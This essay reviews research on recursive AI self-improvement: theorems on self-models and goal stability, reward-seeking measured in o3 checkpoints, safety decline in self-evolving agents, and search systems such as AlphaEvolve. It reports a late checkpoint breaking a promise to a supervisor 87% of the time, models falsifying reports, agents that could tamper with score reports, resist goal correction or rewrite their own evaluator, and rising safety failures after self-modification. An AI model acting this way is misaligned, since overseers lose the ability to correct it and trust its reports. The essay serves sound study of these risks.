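Such a system must contain a body, a description of the whole body and an interpreter that can expand the description. Zhang and colleagues prove this by considering an edit that changes nothing. To write out the edited program, the system must produce its own complete source code, so it must have a complete description. A finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, so the system must store the description in a form that another part expands, as a quine does.

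No system can meet the second condition exactly as stated, because an edit could replace the entire program with blanks, leaving nothing able to edit. Exempting destructive edits would solve this. The proof also assumes that the system writes out its successor from scratch, which is a more serious problem because a program can change one line in place without reproducing the others.

The introspection threshold conjecture goes beyond both theorems. Under this conjecture, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first self-improving version has the architecture above. An informal version is that AI systems below a critical level of self-modelling accumulate errors and stall, while systems at or above it make real gains in each round. Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models lack a faithful model of how they process inputs, make mistakes and respond to changes.

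The theorems do not show that a system needs such a model. A quine has a complete description of itself but cannot predict or improve anything. A system also doesn't need to be able to edit every part of itself to improve. An AI system might improve for a long time by changing its weights and tools while the routine that loads its files stays the same.

### Outside help, random changes and systems that edit each other

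An external evaluator is compatible with the necessity theorem. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outside score can replace V in deciding which changes to keep, but cannot give the system the access to its own text that it needs to make them. In that case, self-description is the only self-knowledge the theorem requires. An agent could copy its own code, change a line at random and keep the change only if it passes a test the agent does not control.

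The self-containment condition excludes most real software. An ordinary program can open the file that contains its code, and an agent can likewise read its scaffold. Zhang and colleagues count it as outside help when a hardware instruction reads the code or an operator feeds a model its own weights, and they conclude that a system with such help is not autonomous. But an operating system can provide this access indefinitely without human involvement. The theorem is no reason to think that a system with access to its files would stop improving.

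The other condition, directedness, excludes random changes, which Zhang and colleagues place in von Neumann's degenerative regime, below the threshold. But von Neumann's machine is above his threshold and still undergoes random mutation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that mutation and inheritance can produce more sophisticated machines. Von Neumann's machine shows that a system can acquire heritable new functions without simulating itself or directing the changes, and selection by its environment could then favour the useful ones. It does not show that a system can do without a self-description, because it already has one.

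This may also require simpler machinery than von Neumann's. In *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise*, Salzberg and Sayama review self-replicating patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to local rules. They argue that constructors able to build any machine meet the conditions for complexity to grow through evolution in principle, but that much simpler replicators may meet scaled-down conditions in practice.

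Two agents could take turns rewriting each other's files. While one runs, the other's files do not change, so they can serve as their own description, and von Neumann's reason for keeping a separate one does not apply. Together the agents can rewrite all of their code, although neither contains a description of itself. A laboratory has a similar arrangement when one model helps to train another. Each agent needs the other's help, but they need none from outside the pair. Whether this counts as *self*-improvement depends on whether the self is one agent or the pair, but that choice does not affect how far the improvement can go.

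### What a program cannot foresee

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on self-evaluation. They use Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs cannot decide about other programs, to show that V cannot judge every program correctly. The same is true of the automatic gates in Moser and colleagues' proof. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having V judge only what happens within T steps.

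This makes V's evidence much like that of an external evaluator with a time limit. The simulation may be safer than a real run, but an exact step-by-step simulation usually takes at least as much computation.

A program that simulates itself from the beginning also cannot finish the simulation. Suppose T is 1,000 and each simulated step takes at least one real step. ω starts by simulating ω, and the simulated copy does the same. When the 1,000 steps run out, the copy is still running its own simulation, so ω never observes how it scores or rewrites a program. Raising T does not help, because the copy's simulation becomes longer too. ω could simulate only the part of itself that does its ordinary task, but then its self-model would be partial.

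There is also a general argument against exact self-prediction. Suppose a program P could always forecast whether another program will print 0 or 1 before that program prints anything. Kleene's theorem lets one write a program D that runs P on D's own text, waits for the forecast and prints the other digit. P must then be wrong about D or too slow.

Burks sets out two older arguments of this kind in his commentary in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. In Richard's paradox, one lists every expression that defines a function from the natural numbers to 0 and 1, then defines a new function that differs from the nth function at the number n. The new definition seems to belong on the list, but it cannot match any entry. Alan Turing used the same step to prove that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether that machine will halt. Burks thought von Neumann had this parallel in mind when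 he warned against machines that examine themselves.

The limit applies to forecasts that are exact, cover every case and reach the program in time for it to act on them. A program can still predict much of its own behaviour approximately. An outsider with a faster computer could predict D exactly by running it to the end, provided that D did not receive the forecast. The outsider would then predict D better than D could predict itself, which is the reverse of privileged access.

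Zhang and colleagues accept that a program can trust its successor only approximately, and only over the T steps. They still hold that sustained self-improvement requires a complete functional self-model, with which a system can simulate itself, detect its errors and predict the effects of changes. But they have no numerical measure of how close a language model comes to having such a self-model, and they leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. This makes the conjecture hard to test, because whether a loop stalls or keeps going, one can always attribute the result to the quality of its self-model.

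### Do capable agents have to model themselves?

Some theorems that a competent agent must contain a model also seem to support this conclusion. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can fully observe an environment with a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

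Richens and colleagues prove that one can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent goals it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the agent might have to commit to one of two plans, one that succeeds if a door opens at least 30 times in 100 attempts and one that succeeds if it opens fewer times. Its choice is evidence of how often the door opens. If the true probability of the door opening is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error in the estimate is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 subgoals and 0.05 for goals with 201. But a second theorem shows that an agent can be optimal at goals about the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

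The model in these theorems is of the environment. Extending the result to self-knowledge would require treating the agent's code as part of the environment and its edits to that code as actions. The assumptions would then be hard to meet. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, but an agent that deletes part of itself may be unable to restore it. It must also observe the whole state, which would include all of its own workings. Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains.

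Under the theorem, an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long research projects probably has to encode an accurate model of the system it is changing. If it is changing its successor, the model is of the successor. A simple loop that makes one edit and keeps it if the score improves has only a one-step goal, so the theorem does not require it to have a model.

The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, has the even broader slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, it proves only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the disorder of its environment must respond to each state in a fixed way. One then interprets this response as a model, even though it can be the same in every state. If the best way to keep a tank at a steady temperature is to leave the heater on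 one setting, a controller that does nothing else counts as a model of the tank. The theorem does not show that the controller can predict the tank's behaviour, let alone its own.

### Independent evaluation instead of self-knowledge

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that improvement depends on independent evaluation. They start with a model that trains its successor on its own outputs. Let Q be the probability distribution of the model's outputs and R that of its successor's. The successor's average training loss is

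H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the randomness of Q, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R departs from Q and is zero only when the two are the same. Under this objective, the best possible successor is an exact copy, which would model its parent's outputs perfectly but be no better than its parent. Modeling itself accurately therefore does not give a system a direction in which to improve.

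In practice, the successor trains on a limited sample and may get worse. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each generation adopts the frequencies found in N samples from the previous one. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/N with each generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations. Zhang and colleagues accept that even a system with a perfect self-model can degrade when trained on its own outputs, but they treat this as a separate obstacle.

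Outside data can correct the drift even if its share shrinks towards zero. In another simplified model, each generation mixes its parent's distribution with a fixed outside one. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the initial error eventually disappears because the shares add up without limit. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the total is finite and half of the error remains forever.

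Correction can come from rules or a checker instead of data. A chess program can generate all its own training games because the rules determine who won. A theorem prover can write its own conjectures and proofs if a sound checker rejects the invalid proofs. In both cases, the loop can run without people as long as something other than the current model determines whether a change succeeded. Zenil and colleagues argue that a system that supplies its own proposals, targets and judgements may only become more self-consistent.

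Their mathematics shows that imitation alone does not steer a system toward improvement. A system that checks its own work is doing more than imitating, so the result does not prove that every improving loop needs an external evaluator. They also use "independent" broadly. If a model proposes factors of a large number and then multiplies them with a calculator, the answer does not depend on the model's confidence, even though the model operates the calculator. A system could therefore do much of its own evaluation without introspection, as long as it could not choose the results.

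Zenil and colleagues think the hardest case is research in which the evaluator must also improve. A system studying an unfamiliar process may have to decide what to measure and which experiments would distinguish between competing explanations. If it is studying its own weaknesses, it could run those experiments on copies of itself.

Moving the evaluator inside the system creates another problem, because the system might rewrite it. Zhang and colleagues infer from their completeness theorem that no rule in a program's code is permanently safe from the program's own edits, including the rule for what counts as an improvement. Only a barrier that the program cannot rewrite could guarantee that this rule survives. The theorem is about which rewrites are possible, so it doesn't establish whether a program would ever change the rule.

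## Whether self-improvement needs stable goals

If a program can change its own standard of improvement, whether it must keep the same goals to go on improving is a separate question from whether its goals will stay the same as it improves. For example, a coding agent could keep improving while its goals changed, if each version wrote better programs than the last but gave less weight to what its users wanted.

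### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro made the best-known argument that goals survive self-improvement in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A goal-directed agent chooses the action it expects to serve its current goal best, and one possible action is changing that goal. Suppose a program that runs a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If it changed its goal to making staples, its later versions would make fewer paperclips. The program would judge that outcome by its current goal and so would keep the goal.

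According to this argument, a goal-directed agent keeps its goals stable because it is competent. The argument gives no reason to think that the agent needs stable goals to be competent. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a formal version, proving that an agent will not modify its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain in expected utility. The Gödel machine likewise uses its existing utility function to judge any change to that function.

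### Three ways of valuing the future

Omohundro's conclusion depends on how the agent calculates value, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed. In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world. The other selects the utility function, or the policy (the rule for choosing actions), that the agent will use from the next step on. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the value Q of an action:

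- Hedonistic: Q = E[u′ + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u + γV(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u + γV(π′)]

Here u and π are the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ are the ones it would have after the action. V is the value of everything that follows, calculated in the same way, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less.

The hedonistic agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have when they occur. The ignorant agent scores them with its present function, but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but takes into account that its changed version will choose its actions.

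Their example is an agent that is rewarded for winning at chess. A bug in the text interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose ten games remain, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and there is no discounting. The agent now wins 60% of its games. After the change, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another and would win 10%.

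| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent calculates a value of 10 because the new function will score every game as 1, whoever wins. The ignorant agent assumes its present policy will still choose the moves, so the command seems to make no difference and the agent may submit it by accident. Only the realistic agent counts the five extra games it would lose.

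Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. They prove this one step at a time. An optimal agent never selects a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation, because that policy has a lower expected value than the original. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as one that produces the same decisions faster. It could also tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, because that would leave the utility function unchanged.

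To reach the figure of 1 in the table, the realistic agent has to know that the command changes its own utility function and predict how a player with the new function would play. Both the knowledge and the prediction belong to its self-model. It must also judge the prediction by its present function, which depends more on how it makes decisions than on what it knows. The agent needs no introspective access for any of this, since it could install the new function in a copy of itself and count how many games the copy wins. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification does, and leave open how it might learn this.

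The theorem is about preserving goals. Its agent already chooses optimally at the start, so it has little room to improve. Stable goals may even hinder improvement. An agent usually expects unfamiliar actions to yield less utility than familiar ones, so a realistic agent might modify itself to never explore, and then learn less about how to do better. It would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its goals.

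### Which imperfections grow

No real agent chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) kept the realistic way of valuing the future but allowed four kinds of imperfection, each limited in size by a small number, ε. An agent might choose actions slightly worse than the best one, have a utility function that differs slightly from what people want, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate.

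Only imperfect choice gets worse through self-modification. After t steps, the most value that such an agent can lose is

min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) )

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most value that any agent could obtain. If γ is 0.9, that maximum is 10. With ε at 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 the agent may have lost everything. An error of 0.01 in the utility function, by contrast, costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, however long the agent runs. An error of the same size in its beliefs costs at most about 1.65. Both losses start out larger than the loss from imperfect choice, but they do not grow.

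The growth comes from discounting. A loss of 1 at step 45, discounted to step 1, is only about 0.0097. This is within the agent's tolerance of 0.01, so the agent may adopt a successor that will lose 1 at step 45. An agent that cannot modify itself applies the same tolerance again at step 45, so it cannot lose more than 0.01 then. Once an agent has modified itself, its later versions may no longer apply the original tolerance. By contrast, an agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function rejects every successor that would do worse by that function, so the error stays the same size from one version to the next.

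The agents in this model have beliefs only about their environment, and they know exactly what each modification to themselves does. An agent that misjudged its possible successors would sometimes pick one slightly worse than the best, and errors of this kind grow. By this reasoning, an inaccurate self-model threatens an agent's goals more than an inaccurate model of the world does.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would come near them. The researchers also assume that nobody corrects the agent. If an external evaluator compared each successor with the original goal and rejected any that fell more than 0.01 short, the shortfall could not build up past that limit, whatever the agent knew about itself. But the evaluator would have to measure each successor's value over the long run, which a short test cannot do.

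### A goal that moved during training

Language models have no stored utility function that developers could compare before and after a change. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that it produces more of the outputs that a grader, usually an automated program, scores highly. The model may learn to pursue either the task its developers intended or a high score from the grader. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so developers cannot tell from a rising score which goal it learned.

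*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The study used four checkpoints, copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive stages of one training run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

For each test, the researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, the difference between the copies showed how much beliefs about the grader influenced the model. The documents gave users a different preference from the grader's because a model that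 learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it, and follow it for their sake.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this for every pair among four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. For each pair, they used three matters of coding style and swapped which authority preferred which option. They ran the resulting 36 trained copies per checkpoint on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints favored the grader's preference more strongly over that of each other authority. Results changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

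The next experiment involved something more serious than coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

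The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. So the late checkpoint could appear more honest than the early one or far less honest, depending on what it thought the grader wanted. The method shows that what guided the model's behaviour changed during a single run, but not whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

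Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

### Which traits spread

If goals can change during training, it would help to predict the direction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward can help in every environment, whereas a trick for passing one kind of software test helps only where that test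 appears. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

This matters for automated research because, in a loop aimed at general ability, there is a reason to train successors on many kinds of task. That variety makes a successor more widely useful, but it could also make it more likely to pursue the grader's approval.

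A trait can spread during training even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, to reinforcement learning. The equation relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and success. For example, if the best answers to a set of problems tended to sound overconfident, training on correctness alone would make a model sound more overconfident. In a simulation with a small, fully known set of actions, the researchers kept the reward function the same and varied how common the trait was at first and how strongly it correlated with action quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation matched both changes closely.

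The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts for full-scale training that use the replicator equation, a related tool from population genetics. In the equation's simplest form, a behaviour grows at a rate proportional to s·p(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs that show the behaviour and s is its advantage in reward. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in half of all outputs grows about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. The developers fitted one constant to a single run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. With that constant and measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, they could also predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

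People made these forecasts by sampling the model's outputs and scoring them. A research loop needs good measurements of the current model to anticipate this kind of drift, but those measurements don't have to come from the model itself.

### Agents that become more capable and less safe

People ran the training in all of these cases. In other experiments, agents change themselves, and researchers then test whether the agents still behave safely. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. The researchers also tracked models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model learns from problems that it sets for itself. Every ten training steps, they gave the models harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, and the share of safe responses fell steadily as training went on.

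Changes to memory can have a similar effect. The agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) saved their experience of past tasks and drew on it later. Every 20 steps, researchers measured how often attempts to make the agents do something harmful succeeded. The success rate rose sharply early on, stayed high, and didn't return to its initial level for any model. Safety declined further in trials of more than 800 steps. The agents became less safe even though all their saved experience came from harmless tasks.

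*SEABench* (2026) compared the capability and safety of agents that had modified themselves with those of unmodified versions, using three base models and three kinds of component that the agents could change, such as their tools and skills. Task completion rose in eight of the nine combinations, by 2.5 to 33.8 percentage points (14.5 on average). In the ninth, it fell by 12.5 points because the agent made poor changes to its own tools and skills. The modified agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (about 32%), while the unmodified agents had 833 in the same number of attempts (about 24%). These rates do not show how often agents would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately searched for conditions that would expose failures.

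### Whether the improvement depended on the goals

In *SEABench*, agents usually got better at their tasks while their safety got worse. Improvement therefore does not require safety behaviour to stay the same, at least over loops this short. It is less certain that the agents' goals changed. An agent that takes more dangerous actions may have been pursuing task completion all along and acquired tools or habits that make it less cautious. Højmark and colleagues came closer to measuring a goal, and found that it changed during a training run meant to raise capabilities. But they did not compare how capable the four checkpoints were, and o3 was not directing its own training.

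A self-improvement loop could survive changes in the model's goals. In reinforcement learning, the reward function can stay the same while the model's reasons for satisfying it change, and the model can still get better at whatever the reward measures. The same is true of any loop with an external evaluator, as long as the agent still tries to do well on the test. If the agent's new goals gave it a reason to do badly, or to cheat through reward hacking, real progress could stop even though the test had not changed.

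A system that sets its own standard has no outside test to keep it improving, so whether it continues after its goal changes depends on the new goal. A chess agent that gives itself a utility of 1 for every outcome has no further reason to improve at anything. If a fault instead changed the agent's goal from winning at chess to winning at Go, the agent would still have a reason to make its search faster, because faster search helps in both games.

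## Experiments: improving AI by search and outside tests

Researchers have built several systems that improve machine-learning methods, apparently without needing to model themselves. In each system, one component proposes changes, an external evaluator scores them, and the system keeps the best. The proposers range from a random number generator to a language model trained on much of what people have written about machine learning.

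### Evolving learning algorithms from empty programs

The clearest case of blind search is *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google project that searched for complete learning algorithms. It represented each algorithm as a program with three functions. "Setup" gives the variables their starting values, "Predict" produces an answer for an example, and "Learn" adjusts the variables once the correct answer is known. All three functions started empty, and the search could fill them with 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

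The search kept a population of 100 to 1,000 programs on each processor and repeated four steps:

1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick about ten programs at random and find the one with the best score.
3. Copy it.
4. Usually, change the copy at random, by inserting or deleting an instruction, replacing all the instructions in one function, or altering one detail of an instruction, such as a constant.

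Each program was scored on its accuracy at small tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart in heavily compressed pictures. Nothing in the process predicted whether a mutation would help, and the programs had no access to their own code. Real and colleagues mention earlier attempts to find programs that improve themselves, and say they dropped this "self-reflexivity requirement".

In one experiment, a small neural network generated the correct answers, and the researchers allowed the search only the operations that such a network needs. The search reinvented backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight contributed to an error. In later experiments, with the full set of operations and real images, the search found several other techniques that researchers already used. The best evolved algorithm classified 84.1% of full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.2%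 for a hand-designed two-layer network whose tuning used as much computation as the whole search.

The search also adapted to the training conditions. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could be longer. When the images came from ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the weights, which no run did in the control condition. Real and colleagues do not know why this happened, so a loop can apparently find and keep a change that nobody involved understands.

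All this took a very large number of trials. Even for fitting a straight line, only about one random program in 10 million did better than a standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on that task, and its lead grew on harder tasks because later discoveries built on earlier ones. Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and the largest experiments used 10,000 processes. At those rates, a typical five-day run would test between 9 and 43 trillion programs.

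People still decided which algorithms the search could find. For instance, the programs processed one example at a time, so they could not include techniques that work on batches of examples. The evolved algorithms classified images and played no part in the search, so the loop was not recursive.

### When people put the knowledge into the search space

Neural architecture search automates a narrower job. Experts design the parts of a neural network, and the search looks for a good way to connect them. By 2019 researchers had developed elaborate methods for this, including ENAS, in which reinforcement learning trains one network to propose the structure of another.

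Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, chose network arrangements at random and stopped testing the weak ones early. On a standard language task, random search reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 56.4, compared with a published 56.3 for ENAS. On an image task, the error rates were 2.85% for random search and 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS, which uses gradients to choose the arrangement, still did better. But when Li and Talwalkar let all the random candidates share one set of weights, so that each test took much less computation, random search set a new record on the language task and roughly matched DARTS on images. They compared their results with published figures, some of which they could not reproduce. None of the 12 recent papers they checked had released everything needed to repeat its results exactly.

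Real and colleagues explain that such comparisons come out so close because researchers had built the search spaces to be full of good solutions, so even a random choice was often good. AutoML-Zero's search space contained so few good programs that random sampling found none once the task was nonlinear. A proposer's ability to predict what will work therefore matters most when good candidates are rare, and people can make them more common by designing the space well.

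### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, edits programs with language models instead of random mutation (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that can be changed, and provides an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. In each cycle, a controller puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt with their scores and asks a Gemini model for an edit. It then runs the edited program and stores it with its own scores. A fast model supplies most of the candidates, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ideas. Candidates can face increasingly hard tests, so that weak ones are eliminated with little computation.

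In one task, AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using as few multiplications as possible. It found a method that needs 48, while the best earlier method in this setting, from 1969, needed 49. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate to whole or half values to rule out approximate solutions. The result therefore did not depend on Gemini's ability to judge its own answers.

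AlphaEvolve also improved the code that trains Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made the kernel for that operation (a small, heavily used piece of code) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This meets the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, because Gemini models proposed a change that makes later Gemini models faster to train. The effect is small, since halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips.

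Proposing the faster kernel required knowledge of matrix multiplication and computer hardware, but not of the kernel's role in Gemini's own training. An equally skilled model from another company could have made the same proposal and passed the same test. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts, a modest form of self-editing, but it varies and selects them like any other text.

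People supplied a good deal of knowledge about the problem and the agent. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator and that writing a good one can be hard. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They presumably learned, in part, how the agent responds to a particular score. If so, the process used knowledge of the agent's habits, but the experts held that knowledge.

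### DiscoRL

People normally design the rules by which reinforcement learning changes an agent, but Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) had a system called DiscoRL learn one. Like AutoML-Zero, DiscoRL starts without a useful learning rule, but it does not rely on random mutation to find one.

DiscoRL stores its learning rule in a neural network, the meta-network, which determines what each agent minimises as it learns. The meta-network's weights are random at first, so the rule is too. Many agents learn by this rule, each in its own environment. The system then estimates how well they perform and calculates a meta-gradient, the direction in which to adjust the meta-network so that agents would perform better. After many rounds, the rule can train new agents in environments that were not used to discover it.

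The first version learned from 57 Atari games and performed well in two sets of unfamiliar environments. A second version learned from those environments too. Oh and colleagues found that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that performance rose with the number and diversity of training environments. The researchers chose the environments and built the procedure for calculating the meta-gradient, and the environments' rewards provided the test.

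The meta-gradient estimates the effect of a small change before the system makes it, so this is not blind search. The estimate is technically information about the system, but the training code calculates it from the agents' performance, and neither the agents nor the rule needs to understand it.

DiscoRL's agents make extra predictions whose meaning the researchers left open. Some of these came to predict large upcoming rewards, and others the agent's future policy entropy, which is how evenly it will spread its choices among the available actions. By the broad definition, a prediction of one's own behaviour that helps to guide learning is a small self-model. The search created this self-model, so the search did not need it to start.

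### The training-script loops of 2026

In Karpathy's AutoResearch loop, which is simpler than either of these systems, an agent edits a training script and keeps the edits that lower the loss. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that on nanochat, a small language-model project, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that transferred beyond the trials. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The company Prime Intellect later ran the same kind of loop for 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline.

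Gains are smaller when people have already optimised the script. *PACEvolve* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to speed up Modded NanoGPT, a training script that runs on eight graphics processors, and cut its time from 142.8 seconds to 140.2, or 1.8%. The agent found that the processors were waiting for data and loaded it in advance, which saved 0.9 seconds. Changes to the training settings saved another 0.7 seconds, and a better schedule for the length of text the model reads saved 0.6. One further change saved the rest.

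*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) adds reinforcement learning, with each code edit as an action and the model's validation score as the reward. The system outperformed human experts and a simpler language-model loop on a nanochat benchmark. Its "self-evaluation module" stops unpromising experiments early, which makes the search up to 2.4 times as efficient. Despite its name, the module evaluates the experiment in progress, so it has to make forecasts about the network being trained but not about the agent.

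The prompts in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) show how little such an agent needs to be told about itself. They give it the goal, the type of model and training software, the dataset, the hardware limits, the range of permitted settings and the history of earlier trials. In one version, the agent can change anything in the training script, but a second file that the script relies on is read-only. None of these items describes the agent. The history does record how its earlier proposals turned out, so it could learn from it which of its hunches tend to fail. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes such an agent mathematically as a policy

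π(cₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

which chooses the next experiment, cₜ, on the basis of the history of earlier ones, Hₜ₋₁.

### Where "blind" stops being accurate

Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with a prompt for improving an image classifier. The model's output includes the claims that the network is too small and that AdamW, a common optimisation method, is generally a better choice than the related method Adam. These predictions about what will work guide the search. But they concern image classifiers and optimisation methods, and a model could make them without any information about its own abilities.

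The most direct way to measure the value of this knowledge would be to run the same loop twice with the same test, once with a language model's edits and once with random ones. The published comparisons are less direct. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve* summarises experiments in which the developers removed one part of the system at a time. Results got worse when they used only small language models, removed the background information from the prompts, or always asked for improvements to the original program instead of building on earlier successes. So both the language model's knowledge and the record of what had worked helped.

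AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions and gained nothing from larger models. The two systems differ in many other ways, so better proposals may not fully explain why AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples. Chen and colleagues also describe LEVI, whose better search design made up for its smaller language models. Evidence on reinforcement learning algorithms was also scarce for years. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note a severe lack of comparisons between the methods for discovering them.

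When each test is slow, proposals have to be better than random. At five minutes per test, 700 experiments take about 58 hours on one processor. Testing 10 million random programs, the number AutoML-Zero needed on average to find one good method for fitting a straight line, would take about 95 years. The comparison is unfair to random search, because Karpathy's agent started from a script that already worked. Still, a loop with five-minute tests cannot try trillions of programs as AutoML-Zero did.

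### How a better test can replace better foresight

A loop can also be made more reliable without foresight. Suppose that 2% of proposed changes are real improvements, slightly below the roughly 3% in Karpathy's 700 experiments. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of the real improvements and, because results vary randomly between runs, 5% of the other changes. Of 1,000 proposals, 20 are real improvements, and 18 of those pass. Of the other 980, 49 pass by mistake, so only 18 of the 67 accepted changes, or 27%, are real improvements.

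In general, if a fraction r of proposals are real, and the test passes a fraction t of the real ones and f of the others, the real share of accepted changes is

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

The table compares three ways of raising that share.

| For every 1,000 proposals | Real changes accepted | Others accepted | Real share | Tests per real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 49 | 27% | 56 |
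| Better proposals: 10% are real | 90 | 45 | 67% | 11 |
| Better test: 0.5% of the others pass | 18 | 4.9 | 79% | 56 |
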